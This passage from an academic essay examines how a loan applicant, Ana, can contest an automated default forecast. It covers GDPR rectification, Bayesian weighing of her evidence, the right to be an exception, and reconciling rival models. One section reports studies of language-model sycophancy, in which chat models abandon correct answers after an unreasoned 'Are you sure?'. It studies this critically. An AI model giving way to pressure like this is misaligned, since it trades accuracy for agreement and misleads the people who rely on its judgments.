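Häuselmann and Custers argue that the right to rectification fails when the data are a prediction. In their view, a person who wants to replace the controller's data must offer objectively verifiable evidence that the new data are accurate. A birth certificate can verify a date of birth, but no evidence can verify a statement about the future, because the event that would confirm or refute it hasn't happened. The controller can therefore reject the request even if the prediction is bad. They call this the verifiability problem.

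Another obstacle is that Ana needs evidence for the figure she wants, say a 0.15 probability of default, as well as evidence against 0.24. Häuselmann and Custers describe a similar problem with software that infers emotions from faces or voices. Someone the software labels as angry can only reply that she wasn't, and her word isn't objective evidence. Ana is in a weaker position because that person at least knows how she felt, while Ana may sincerely intend to repay but doesn't know whether she will lose her job in June.

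The article appeared before the final judgment in *Deldits*, and the strict standard it describes comes mostly from courts other than the CJEU. The European Court of Human Rights asked for "objectively verifiable evidence" in a case about a Moldovan man's recorded ethnicity. A Dutch court wanted errors to be easily and objectively verifiable in a dispute over the date a pupil had left a school, and a German court referred to objective reality in a dispute over a date of birth. Häuselmann and Custers acknowledge that all these cases concerned facts that someone could check. The CJEU's standard is looser because it asks for evidence that the person can reasonably supply, so the problem may be less severe than they feared.

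Their account also assumes that the outcome would settle the dispute. That is true of a flat prediction that Ana will default, but a forecast of 0.24 is compatible with either outcome, so waiting would not resolve the dispute for her. The lender's records of earlier borrowers already provide some evidence. If people with files like Ana's had defaulted at half the rate the model forecast, this could be verified from the records today, though it would not be conclusive against the figure for Ana.

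The obstacle for Ana is that only the lender has these records. *Deldits* limits the evidence that a controller may reasonably demand from a person, and it would be odd to require evidence that only the controller has. The CJEU has not yet had to decide whether the burden should then shift to the lender.

### Whether the right covers forecasts at all

One way to avoid the verifiability problem is to confine rectification to the facts that go into a forecast. Priit Pikamäe, the Advocate General who advised the CJEU in *SCHUFA*, wrote that people could use the right if the data used for scoring proved inaccurate. Häuselmann and Custers read this as excluding the score itself. They say the court rightly declined to follow him, but they also note that it did not discuss rectification, so it did not reject his view.

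Under this approach, the lender would owe Ana nothing more once it had removed the false debt. The approach is practical, because every applicant would prefer a lower forecast and a lender could hardly function if it had to debate the correct figure with each of them. But it fits the legislation poorly. Article 16 refers to inaccurate personal data without separating inputs from outputs, and official guidance on profiling applies the right to both. Read literally, an inputs-only rule would also let the lender delete the debt but keep the 0.30 it had calculated from it. Ana could prove that number wrong by having the calculation repeated without the debt, so there is no good reason to deny her a correction.

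Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2020 that the accuracy principle applies to opinions about people. Häuselmann and Custers take a similar position on forecasts, reasoning that if a human assessor's opinion can be inaccurate, a machine's assessment can be too. They accept that the right to correction shouldn't let people rewrite value judgements, because this would interfere with the assessor's freedom of expression. But they doubt that a company can claim this freedom for the output of its software.

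This would allow Ana to call 0.24 inaccurate, but she would still need a way to test whether it is. Häuselmann and Custers infer from *Nowak* that the required accuracy should rise with the stakes, so a lender would have to meet a higher standard than a service recommending films. But accuracy in this sense describes a model's performance over many people, so Ana could know whether the lender met the standard and still not know whether 0.24 is too high for her. A general standard would help her mainly as grounds for asking a regulator to examine the model.

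They also ask whether a correct credit score is one calculated correctly from accurate data or a fair assessment in which the person can recognise herself. Ana's 0.24 passes the first test, but she doesn't recognise herself in it. The second test gives her more grounds to dispute the score, but a borrower who is likely to default may not recognise herself in her forecast either.

Matsumi and Solove (2025) argue in *The Prediction Society* that the law should not test predictions for accuracy. Predictions, they write, exist "in the twilight between truth and falsehood" until the event occurs, and a right to correct false data can't deal with them. According to Häuselmann and Custers, Matsumi and Solove think the real issue is whether a prediction is fair and avoids unwarranted harm. On this view, Ana would not need to prove that 0.24 was wrong. She might argue that it is unfair to hold her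 short time in her current job against her when she moved for a promotion, or that refusing a small loan does her more harm than the risk justifies.

These complaints are reasonable, but the second is about the lender's threshold. The absence of an outcome also doesn't mean that there is nothing to be right or wrong about. It is neither true nor false today that Ana will default, but 0.24 can still fit today's evidence better or worse than other estimates, even if no single estimate is uniquely correct. A fairness test could supplement an assessment of that fit. If it replaced the assessment, a lender with an unreliable forecast could defend itself by showing that it treated everyone the same way.

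### Making the lender justify the forecast

Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, would place more responsibility on the controller. They read *YS* and *Nowak* as limiting data protection law to the data used in an assessment, which leaves people little control over how others evaluate them. They therefore propose a new right covering high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy, damage reputation, or are both hard to verify and used in important decisions. A prediction of loan default that determines who gets a loan would fall into the last group.

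Before using such an inference, the controller would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an inference she considered unreasonable. For example, Ana's lender might have to explain why it uses how long someone has held a job, and how well its forecasts have matched earlier borrowers' outcomes. Ana could then dispute a specific claim with evidence, such as the fact that the lender had tested the model only on homeowners.

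Häuselmann and Custers doubt that this would work. A controller can easily assert that its methods are reliable, and has every reason to, because otherwise it would be admitting a breach of the accuracy principle. It could then answer each request for rectification by pointing to its own published justification. This is a strong objection to letting companies vouch for themselves, but it has less force if the justification has to include figures that an outsider can check, such as forecast and actual default rates for particular groups of borrowers. Even then, good figures would justify using the model without proving that 0.24 is right for Ana.

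They propose reversing the burden of proof by adding a paragraph to Article 16 of the GDPR for data that software has inferred. If a person contested such data, the controller would have to stop using them or change them as she asked, unless it could show that its interests in using the contested version outweighed hers. Article 21 already uses a similar balancing test when people object to the processing of their data.

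Suppose Ana contests 0.24 and asks for 0.15. Under Häuselmann and Custers's proposal, the lender must justify itself, which is clearly better for Ana because the lender has the records of past borrowers. They expect controllers to have to show why their inferences are accurate, but their test is whose interests prevail. A lender could argue that its interest in avoiding bad loans outweighs Ana's interest in a different figure, and a court might agree without examining whether 0.24 was a good forecast. If the lender lost, it would have to accept a number for which Ana had offered no evidence, or stop using the forecast. An applicant without a forecast might not get a loan.

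Shifting the burden of proof to the lender would help her more if the rule specified what the lender had to prove. The rule could require the lender to show that its forecasts had been reliable for borrowers with records like hers, and that it had considered any relevant information she supplied. The lender can prove both before anyone knows whether she will repay.

### Adding a statement to the file

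Ana can already use the second right in Article 16, the right to have incomplete data completed. Jef Ausloos, Michael Veale and René Mahieu have proposed treating rectification of disputed data in much the same way. If the controller had good reasons to disagree with the person, both versions would stay in the system and the controller would have to take account of both.

Silva Gomes describes a case much like the false debt, in which a file correctly records that someone faced legal proceedings over a debt but omits the finding that a third party owed the money. The entry is true but misleading. She argues that such data are incomplete and that the person can therefore have the missing finding added.

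The same argument could bring Ana's rent receipts into the file. She would have to show that the receipts are genuine and that the file is incomplete without them for the purpose of predicting default, but not that 0.24 is wrong. However, Silva Gomes observes that the controller is the first to judge which data are relevant to its purpose, and the lender may answer that its model doesn't use rent payments. Häuselmann and Custers add that the GDPR doesn't make clear what a controller must do with a supplementary statement. If the model has no field for rent, the receipts can stay in Ana's file indefinitely, much like a 100-word statement in an American credit file, while the forecast remains 0.24.

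The statement can still be useful if a person reads the file. While a court or public authority considers the matter, Ana can also ask for a note that an entry's accuracy is disputed. Silva Gomes reports that the controller should not present the data as correct during that time, particularly to third parties. A second lender that received the forecast would then at least know that Ana disputed it.

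### Contesting the decision

Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, Ana has at least the right to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. The CJEU held in *SCHUFA* that a national law authorising such decisions must provide the same safeguards and also require appropriate statistical procedures and measures to correct inaccuracies.

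Ana doesn't have to prove that any data are inaccurate to contest the refusal. She can accept the forecast of 0.24 and argue that the lender should make an exception because the loan is small or her sister will guarantee it. She can also argue that the forecast is too high and show her rent receipts to the person reviewing the case, whether or not the model could have used them.

If she succeeds, the lender may grant the loan without changing the forecast. The 0.24 would stay on her file, where it could raise her interest rate or count against her next application. Correcting the forecast can also leave the decision unchanged. If she won the argument about her data and the lender lowered the forecast to 0.21, she would still not get the loan.

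The two remedies are more similar when a credit agency produces the score. Under *SCHUFA*, the score itself can be the automated decision, so contesting the decision means contesting the score. Article 22 still entitles the person only to a review, not to a different score. Wachter and Mittelstadt consider this remedy insufficient for challenging either inferences or the decisions based on them.

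A lender can also avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer really weigh each application and treat the forecast as one consideration among several, because the refusal then no longer rests solely on automated processing. Ana might then have no right to contest it under Article 22, although the officer making the decision could still listen to her. Whether the hearing is required or voluntary, the GDPR doesn't specify how much weight the person conducting it should give to her rent receipts or to her own account of why she will repay.

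## Weighing what the person says as evidence

Suppose Ana tells the loan officer that she has just signed a permanent job contract, which the lender's model has no field for. Like her rent receipts, the contract may give the lender a reason to change its forecast about her. How far the forecast should change depends on how common such contracts are among borrowers who repay compared with those who default.

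### Evidence the model left out

Freiesleben and colleagues use "overruling evidence" for true information that a model didn't use and that would change the decision if it were added to the model's inputs. A contract that lowered Ana's forecast to 0.21 would be relevant but not overruling, because the decision would stay the same. In their example, a student accused of cheating shows her professor drafts, handwritten notes and a version history to prove that she wrote the text herself. The professor takes this evidence into account, which a model with a fixed list of inputs can't do.

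The case for listening to the person is based on the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1947. It holds that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. A theorem supports this case. An optimal forecaster who uses both the model's data and what the person says makes, on average, no more wrong decisions than one who uses the data alone, because the forecaster can always ignore what the person says and decide as before. A wrong decision here means refusing someone who would have repaid or accepting someone who defaults.

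The theorem's assumptions are strong. Both forecasts must be exactly the probabilities that their information warrants, which no real lender's model achieves. The theorem also compares averages over all applicants, with E known for each of them, so a borrower who would have repaid can still lose a loan because of the new evidence. And the proof assumes that comparing the forecast with the threshold produces the fewest wrong decisions, which is generally true only when the threshold is 0.5.

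At Ana's threshold of 0.20, more evidence can increase the number of wrong decisions. Suppose 200 applicants all have a forecast of 0.15. The lender accepts them, and 30 default. If more evidence had first divided them into 100 people at 0.25 and 100 at 0.05, the lender would have refused the first group, 75 of whom would have repaid, and accepted the second, 5 of whom would have defaulted. That makes 80 wrong decisions instead of 30. But a default costs the lender 4 units and refusing a good borrower costs it 1, which is why it chose 0.20. Its errors therefore cost 120 units without the evidence and 95 with it.

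An optimal forecaster's average loss, weighted this way, can't rise with more evidence. The theorem's argument therefore still gives the lender a reason to look at Ana's contract, but that reason is to limit its own losses, not to treat fewer people wrongly.

### What a job contract is worth

Bayes's rule gives the size of the change. The new odds of default are the old odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the share of defaulters who have the contract divided by the share of repayers who have it:

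new odds = old odds × P(contract | default) / P(contract | repayment)

Both shares have to come from people with files like Ana's, because the 0.24 already reflects her file. If the model uses income and type of employer, for example, a contract may add little new information.

Suppose 20 per cent of comparable defaulters and 50 per cent of comparable repayers hold such a contract. Among 1,000 applicants with a forecast of 0.24, 240 will default and 760 will repay. Contracts are held by 48 of the defaulters and 380 of the repayers. About 11 per cent of contract holders (48 of 428) therefore default, so the lender should approve Ana.

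| What the applicant offers | Defaulters who offer it | Repayers who offer it | Ratio | New forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A job contract | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.112 | accepts |
| A bare protest | 60% | 60% | 1.0 | 0.240 | refuses |
| A job contract, when some are forged | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.202 | refuses |

If borrowers who repay and borrowers who default protest equally often, Ana's protest gives no reason to change the prediction, however sincere it is. If those who repay protested more often, her protest would be weak evidence in her favour, but those likely to default would have a reason to start protesting as soon as they learned that it helped.

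The last row is harsh on Ana, whose contract is genuine. Her contract counts for less as evidence because other people forge theirs, and she misses the threshold by 0.002. The lender can fix this by phoning her employer, since defaulters are much less likely to have a contract that an employer confirms than to have one on paper.

Not having a contract is also evidence of higher risk. Of the 572 applicants without one, 192 default, or about 34 per cent, compared with 24 per cent of the whole group. If the lender lowers the forecast for everyone who shows a contract and leaves the others at 0.24, its forecasts for the group will average about 0.185, which is too low. Applicants have no reason to volunteer bad news, so a lender that relies on what they volunteer will become too optimistic. It could ask everyone about contracts instead. But then, if the same shares of defaulters and repayers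 had contracts, the forecast for an accepted applicant at 0.18 without one would rise to 0.26, and she would lose her loan.

Finding the two shares is the hardest part in practice. A lender that has never recorded contracts can't look them up. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers seldom have a model that covers whatever evidence a person might bring. The person then has to explain why the evidence changes her probability, and she and the lender often end up negotiating. They think the lender has most reason to listen when its model predicts poorly or its prediction about her is very uncertain. They assume that both sides want an accurate decision, and they leave open who should supply and judge the evidence when the person's and the lender's interests conflict.

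The loan officer doesn't need to know the exact shares. To lower Ana's probability of default from 0.24 to 0.20, her odds must fall from 0.316 to 0.25, which requires a ratio of about 0.79 or less. So the officer only has to judge whether contracts are at least 1.27 times as common among repayers as among defaulters.

### When a rare fact should outweigh the formula

Some relevant facts are too rare to have turned up in the data behind a formula. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a professor a 0.90 probability of going to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs, but any sensible person would abandon it, relying on the general knowledge that people with serious leg injuries don't go out much.

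Bayes's rule shows how strong such a fact must be. A 0.90 probability of going out means odds of 9 to 1, so staying at home becomes the better prediction only if the new fact is more than nine times as common among people who stay in as among people who go out. A broken leg easily meets this standard, but a headache or a busy week probably doesn't, although either would be a plausible reason to stay in.

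Meehl warned against departing from formulas often. An expert who is free to make exceptions can find something special about almost anyone, and most of these special facts are much weaker evidence than a broken leg is that someone won't go to the movies. We need outcome data to know how well overrides work in practice, but the arithmetic is already a reason for caution.

Ana's contract is not a broken leg in Meehl's sense. Over 40 per cent of comparable applicants have one, so the lender could record contracts and test whether they improve its forecasts. A closer equivalent would be a relative's deposit, held by the lender as security for the full amount of the loan. Few past borrowers will have had one, but its effect on the lender's risk is obvious.

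Ana's case is also more tempting for an officer than the professor's, because she needs a factor of only 1.27 rather than nine, and many facts could seem that strong. An officer who hears mainly from people just above 0.20 will keep hearing plausible cases for an exception, and small errors in judging the evidence will decide who gets a loan.

### Giving way to a protest without evidence

The logistic regression returns 0.24 however often Ana complains. If the lender used a language model to review disputes, the model might give a different answer after each complaint. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. One way to measure it is to challenge an answer without giving a reason. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that in earlier studies, asking "Are you sure?" led chat models to drop a correct answer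 on 10 to 80 per cent of items, depending on the model and the wording.

Models differ widely on the same test. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports sycophancy rates of 38.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7 per cent for Mistral-7B and 0.8 per cent for Gemma-2-9B when the user objected without saying anything specific. Llama's rate was 32.8 per cent when the user stated an opinion, so an empty objection affected it about as much as a specific one.

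A change of answer can also be an improvement. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) counted changes for the better and for the worse in four small open models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from standard tests, then received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" It could write a reply of limited length before giving its final answer.

The model Qwen3-4B became more accurate after the challenge when it had up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for its reply. It first answered 660 of 1,000 questions correctly. When challenged, it gave up about 90 of its right answers (13.6 per cent) and corrected about 147 of its wrong ones (43.2 per cent), so its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

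Lee derives a rule from these rates. If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, accuracy changes by (1 − a)c − ak. A challenge therefore helps only if a is below a break-even point of c/(c + k), which is 0.76 for Qwen3-4B on these questions. A more accurate model has more right answers to abandon. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, started at 76.6 per cent on a set of science questions, where its break-even point was 74.2 per cent. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points, though the sample was too small to rule out no change.

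*Not One Belief* (2026) reports less favourable results, with empty challenges leading models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones. The length of the replies may explain part of the disagreement, since Lee found that models corrected wrong answers far less often when they had little room to reason. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3 per cent of the correct answers to which it had assigned at least 90 per cent probability.

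It is hard to stop a model from abandoning right answers without also making it correct fewer wrong ones. Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it never abandoned a right answer when it had to reply without reasoning, but its corrections of wrong answers fell from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. Telling the same model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect on short replies. But in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), where users stated false beliefs, a warning against sycophancy raised a Qwen model's share of correct responses by up to 7.2 percentage points.

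These experiments all have an answer key, so the researchers can tell whether a model corrected a mistake or just gave in. Nobody has an answer key for Ana's forecast. If a reviewing model lowered it from 0.24 to 0.15 after she protested, the lender couldn't yet say whether the new number was better, but it could ask what had justified the change.

*BASIL* (2025), a method for assessing sycophancy, makes that question testable by comparing changes in a model's stated probabilities with those Bayes's rule requires. In its example, a model raises its probability from 0.7 to 0.95 after hearing a user's opinion, without receiving any new evidence. This shift counts as sycophantic whatever happened inside the model, and it can be identified before the outcome is known. Deciding what counts as evidence is difficult, because Ana knows things about her finances that the lender doesn't, and her confidence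 might carry a little information.

Tracking probabilities also avoids a weakness of counting changed answers. *Locating Sycophancy* points out that an answer changes only when the user's influence outweighs the model's confidence in it, so the count mixes the two. Counting changed lending decisions has the same problem. If a protest lowered every forecast by 0.03, an applicant at 0.22 would get a loan and Ana would still be refused, though both forecasts had moved equally and without justification.

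Together, the results suggest that a protest should prompt a new check of the file but should not directly change the forecast. The check might show that a debt is in someone else's name. If it finds no error, the forecast should stay at 0.24.

### A promise to repay

Ana may also say, "I will repay." Nearly every applicant would say the same, so under Bayes's rule the statement has almost no value as evidence. But she is committing herself to repay, rather than predicting her behavior as a stranger might.

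In *Promising against the Evidence*, the philosopher Marušić (2013) asks whether we can responsibly promise to do something when the evidence shows a significant chance that we won't. We seem irrational if we believe we will do it, and insincere if we don't. He answers that when an action is up to us, our practical reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe that we will, so we can sometimes rationally believe this against the evidence. *The Promising Puzzle* points out that if promising against the evidence is never acceptable, we shouldn't make many of our most important promises, such as to stay faithful or to quit smoking.

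Marušić and Schwenkler's *Agency and Evidence* describes the general problem as how to consider evidence when deciding what to do without turning the decision into an estimate of what one will do. Their example is a marathon that allocates its places by lottery. A runner can only estimate her chance of winning a place, but she decides whether to train.

Ana's 0.24 combines both kinds of uncertainty. She controls whether she pays the instalment before spending money on other things, but not whether she loses her job in a round of redundancies. If redundancy, illness and similar events account for 21 of the 24 percentage points, even a resolution she was certain to keep would only lower the figure to 0.21, and the lender would still refuse her.

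Suppose instead that most of the risk is up to her. By Marušić's argument, it could then be rational for Ana to believe that she will repay, but the lender doesn't have to believe it too. He allows that an observer whose only aim is prediction, such as a bookmaker, can go by the evidence, and a lender pricing a loan is in much the same position. It might seem disrespectful to judge her resolve by other people's failures, and if it is, the lender's commercial purpose doesn't obviously excuse it. But people who take their own resolutions seriously also look at past failures to learn what precautions to take.

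A person's resolve can become evidence when they take precautions to keep it. Ana could arrange for the instalment to leave her account on payday, or agree to have her employer deduct it from her wages. Either arrangement would make a missed payment less likely. The lender could verify it and compare how often defaulters and repayers had made the same arrangement, so it could weigh her promise in the same way as her contract.

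### The right to be an exception

Even if the lender includes all this evidence in its calculation, Ana might object that it is still judging her by what other people did. Cen and Raghavan (2022) turn this objection into a legal proposal in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. They argue that a decision-maker shouldn't presume that a rule suits a particular person just because it is accurate on average. Before making a decision that would harm someone, the decision-maker should take care to rule out that the person is an exception, with more care for greater harms.

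Cen and Raghavan draw on US death penalty cases. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider each offender's character and record. For statistical rules, Cen and Raghavan propose considering how much relevant information about the person the rule uses, how uncertain its result remains, and how much harm the decision could do.

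A person can invoke the right without showing that the rule made a mistake, so it is useful before the outcome exists. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail can never prove that he would have come to court, but he may be able to show that the judge relied on a rule unsuitable for so serious a decision. Cen and Raghavan imagine a rule that decides sentences by flipping a coin, which wrongs even the people it is right about. A careful decision can turn out badly without violating anyone's right, and a person can't claim to be an exception merely because she dislikes the result.

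They suggest enforcing the right through a procedure modelled on US employment discrimination law. Ana would first show that the lender had neglected one of the three considerations, for example by ignoring her contract. The lender could answer that doing better would take excessive resources or disproportionately harm other people. Ana could still win by proposing a workable alternative, such as checking contracts by phone for applicants within 0.05 of the threshold.

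People often respond to demands for individual judgement by saying that every forecast relies on some group's history. The contract lowers Ana's forecast only because other people with contracts repaid. Likewise, in Meehl's broken-leg example, we expect the professor to stay at home because injured people usually do. A loan officer who interviews Ana and finds her reliable is also comparing her with earlier borrowers, though the officer may not be able to say which ones. If Ana had a right to a forecast that used nobody else's history, the lender would have nothing to base it on.

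Cen and Raghavan largely accept this. They say that judging a person with more information still means holding her responsible for what others did, even if those others resemble her more closely. Some uncertainty would also remain with any amount of information. Their extreme example is confining a newborn for life because a rule predicts the child will commit murder, which most people would reject however much the rule took into account.

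The reply therefore refutes the claim that people have a right to be judged without reference to groups, but it does not refute their actual proposal. Ana can still demand that the lender consider relevant facts about her and ask whether the remaining uncertainty justifies refusing her. The first demand is the principle of total evidence, with the lender expected to make more effort when the harm is greater. The second is harder to apply, because the lender's threshold already accounts for most people at 0.24 repaying.

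The threshold accounts for the lender's lost profit of 1 unit when it refuses someone who would have repaid, but not for the harm to that borrower. If that harm counted for another 0.27 units, the break-even probability would rise to just above 0.24 and the lender should accept Ana. Cen and Raghavan don't say how to measure such harm, and reasonable people could put it above or below 0.27 for a small loan.

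The threshold also treats 0.24 as exact. Another equally accurate model might give Ana 0.15 or 0.33 from the same file, and the lender can't claim to have considered whether she is an exception if it has never checked for such differences.

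## Testing the forecast against a rival forecast

Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when about equally accurate models give the same person different forecasts, as the ovarian tumour models did. Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, describe another example, in which three validated scores for the risk of coronary heart disease use similar risk factors but come from different datasets. For at least 60 per cent of the patients who might receive aspirin, the advice depended on which score the doctor used.

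If one model refuses a loan and an equally accurate one would approve it, the borrower can reasonably ask why the first model's decision should count. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that legal and computing scholars have called this kind of disagreement between models a "crisis of justifiability".

### When seven models refuse and three accept

Researchers call a collection of equally good models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A common definition, which *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses, starts from a reference model and includes every model of the same general type whose error on test data exceeds the reference model's by no more than a small margin. If the reference model misclassifies 15 per cent of borrowers and the margin is one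 percentage point, a model that misclassifies 16 per cent is in the set.

Freiesleben and colleagues define the set as models that result from the same selection process, meet the same performance standard, and differ only in choices such as the random seed or the learning rate. These models also fit the modellers' background knowledge equally well, so the lender has no obvious reason to trust one over the others.

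Their 2026 paper proves a theorem about these sets. Suppose the lender builds ten such models and runs them on Ana's corrected file. Seven put her above 0.20 and three put her below it. Her features warrant either a refusal or a loan. If they warrant a loan, seven of the ten models make the wrong decision, and if they warrant a refusal, three do. Either way, a model drawn at random has at least a 0.3 chance of making the wrong decision about her:

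P(wrong decision) ≥ min{P(refuse), P(accept)}

The 0.3 is the chance that the lender's procedure goes wrong for someone with Ana's file, before anyone knows which model the lender will end up with. It is not the chance that her actual refusal was a mistake. If her features warrant a refusal, the errors all come from the three models that would have given her a loan, and her refusal was correct. We could say that her refusal has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong only if we also assumed that each of the ten models is equally likely to be right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues do say that the models have an equal claim to represent the truth, but the theorem doesn't depend on this or prove it.

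The bound still helps Ana, because a lender whose procedure is wrong on at least three in ten files like hers has a weak case for refusing to review hers again.

The theorem assumes that the model in use is a random draw from the set. The bound doesn't apply if the lender chose its model for a good reason, such as its better predictions for recent borrowers. The theorem also assumes that the file is accurate, so Ana has to get the false debt removed first.

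Drawing models at random is difficult. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing every equally good model is generally intractable, so researchers often sample the set or search it for models with a property they want. A search would break the assumption that the models are drawn at random, because Ana's adviser could look for models that accept her and the lender could look for models that refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend drawing the set at random and without reference to the person's file.

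Ten models also give only a rough estimate, which tends to be too low. If exactly half of all the possible models would refuse Ana, the true bound would be 0.5, but samples of ten would give about 0.38 on average. About a third of those samples would split seven to three or more unevenly. If all ten models refused her, the estimated bound would be zero, even though ten models that share a fault can all be wrong.

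The same split can arise in two ways. Ana's ten forecasts might all lie between 0.18 and 0.22, in which case the models give nearly the same estimate of her risk, and it is close to the threshold. Or they might range from 0.08 to 0.40, which would mean that the lender has little idea what her risk is.

The bound does not give the lender a better forecast to use in either case. The lender could take a majority vote of the ten models, which would go against Ana, or pick one model at random. But neither method checks which models have been right about people like her.

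### Calibration within many groups

Multicalibration, or calibration within each of many overlapping groups, is one way to make that check. For every forecast value r and every group g on a chosen list, it requires that

P(Y = 1 | s = r, the person is in group g) ≈ r

A weaker property, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average forecast in each group match the group's outcome rate. Suppose a model gives 500 tenants a forecast of 0.10 and another 500 a forecast of 0.30, and 20 per cent of each half default. The average forecast for tenants is 0.20, which matches their default rate, so the model is multiaccurate for tenants. It isn't multicalibrated, because both forecasts it gave are wrong.

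An algorithm can produce either property by checking a list of groups one at a time, shifting the forecasts wherever they fail, and repeating until no group fails. Somebody has to write that list, however. Roth and colleagues also point out that two models can be multicalibrated on the same large collection of groups and still disagree about many individuals. Ana's lender might have a model that gives her 0.24 while a rival model gives her 0.12, even though both are calibrated for tenants, nurses and people under 30.

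### How two models correct each other

Roth and colleagues use the disagreement between two models to find the group to test. Their algorithm, Reconcile, takes the two models and the outcomes of people whose data was not used to train either model. The user also sets ε, the smallest difference between forecasts that matters, and α, the share of people about whom the models may still disagree at the end.

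1. Find everyone whose two forecasts differ by more than ε. If they make up less than a share α of the population, stop.
2. Split them into the people for whom the first model's forecast is higher and the people for whom the second model's is.
3. In each group, compare each model's average forecast with the share of people who had the outcome. Square the gap and multiply it by the group's share of the population. Choose the model and group with the largest result.
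4. Shift that model's forecasts for everyone in the group by the gap, so that their average matches the outcomes.
5. Return to step 1 with the changed model.

The split in step 2 guarantees that the test can find a fault. Without it, the first model's forecasts could be higher than the second's for some people and lower for others, and the two averages could be equal. Within either group, the same model's forecast is higher for everybody by more than ε, so the averages also differ by more than ε. At least one model's average must therefore differ from the observed rate by at least ε/2.

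Each shift lowers the changed model's squared error. Suppose a person has forecast f and outcome y, and the algorithm adds Δ to the forecast. The squared error falls by

(f − y)² − (f + Δ − y)² = 2Δ(y − f) − Δ²

For some people this is negative, so their forecasts get worse. But Δ is the average of y − f over the group, so the average fall is 2Δ² − Δ², or Δ². Over the whole population, the error falls by Δ² times the group's share.

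This is also why the process must end. As long as the models disagree about at least a share α of people, one of the two groups contains at least α/2 of the population, and in that group some model has a gap of at least ε/2. Each round therefore reduces one model's squared error by at least αε²/8, or αε²/16 after allowing for the algorithm's rounding. Squared error can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) rounds, where B₁ and B₂ are the two models' initial squared errors.

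### One round with Ana's forecast

In this example, which leaves aside Ana's job contract, the lender's model A gives her 0.24 and its rival B gives her 0.12. With ε set at 0.05, A's forecast is higher than B's by more than ε for 2,000 people in the test data with files like hers.

| In the region of 2,000 people | Model A | Model B | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast, or share who defaulted | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
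| Number of defaults | 500 expected | 260 expected | 280 |
| Shift needed | −0.11 | +0.01 | |

If the borrowers default independently, the observed rate has a standard error of about 0.008. Model A's average is 14 standard errors too high, while chance could easily explain B's error. The algorithm subtracts 0.11 from A's forecast for everyone in the region. Ana's forecast falls from 0.24 to 0.13, which is below the threshold, so the lender should approve her. A's mean squared error in the region falls by 0.11², or 0.0121. If the region contains a tenth of the borrowers in the data, A's overall error falls by 0.00121.

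The shift would lower a forecast of 0.10 in the region to −0.01, which the lender would have to replace with zero. The lender must also keep running model B, because the new rule subtracts 0.11 from A's forecast wherever it exceeds B's by more than 0.05. The corrected model is no longer an ordinary logistic regression. Roth and colleagues partly explain predictive multiplicity by this change of type. Modellers usually look for the best model of one fixed type, and several may tie for best. They can always use two tied models that disagree substantially to build a better one, but it may be of a different type.

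The test could also have gone against Ana. If 30 per cent of the 2,000 had defaulted, model B would have been the worse of the two, and the algorithm would have raised B's forecasts by 0.17, bringing hers to 0.29. A later round could have raised her forecast from A as well.

### Agreement without truth

Ana's new forecast of 0.13 is based on evidence about 2,000 people, and the shift applies equally to all of them. Suppose that half of them are in a group where 24 per cent default and half are in a group where 4 per cent do. The overall rate is still 14 per cent, and the shift still lowers A's squared error. But if Ana is in the first group, 0.24 was the better forecast for her, and the correction has made her forecast worse.

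Roth and colleagues say explicitly that their method guarantees that the models will agree, not that they will be right. Each update makes a model more accurate, but the process stops when the two models agree, which may be well before either is right. Models trained on the same borrowers can share a flaw, such as not using rent payments, and comparing them will not reveal it.

Agreement can even come from the training method. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) proves that several common methods make the forecasts of two models converge when the models are trained separately on independent samples. These methods include combining more models and growing deeper decision trees. If a lender used one of them, all its models might refuse Ana, which would show that its forecast was stable but not that it was correct.

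Roth and colleagues mention a finer variant of the test that groups people by the pair of forecasts they receive. It would compare Ana only with borrowers to whom A gives about 0.24 and B about 0.12, which would make the comparison more relevant to her. But there might be only 80 such borrowers, and with a default rate of 14 per cent the standard error would be about 0.04 instead of 0.008, making the comparison much less precise.

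This evidence doesn't show that Reconcile solves the reference class problem, which is that a person belongs to many groups with different outcome rates. Chang and colleagues present it as a solution, but Roth and colleagues deny that their method resolves the problem. The method has a sound basis for picking out a group, since two serious models conflict there, but a different rival model would have picked out a different group and might have given Ana a different forecast.

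### Kasey and the last one per cent

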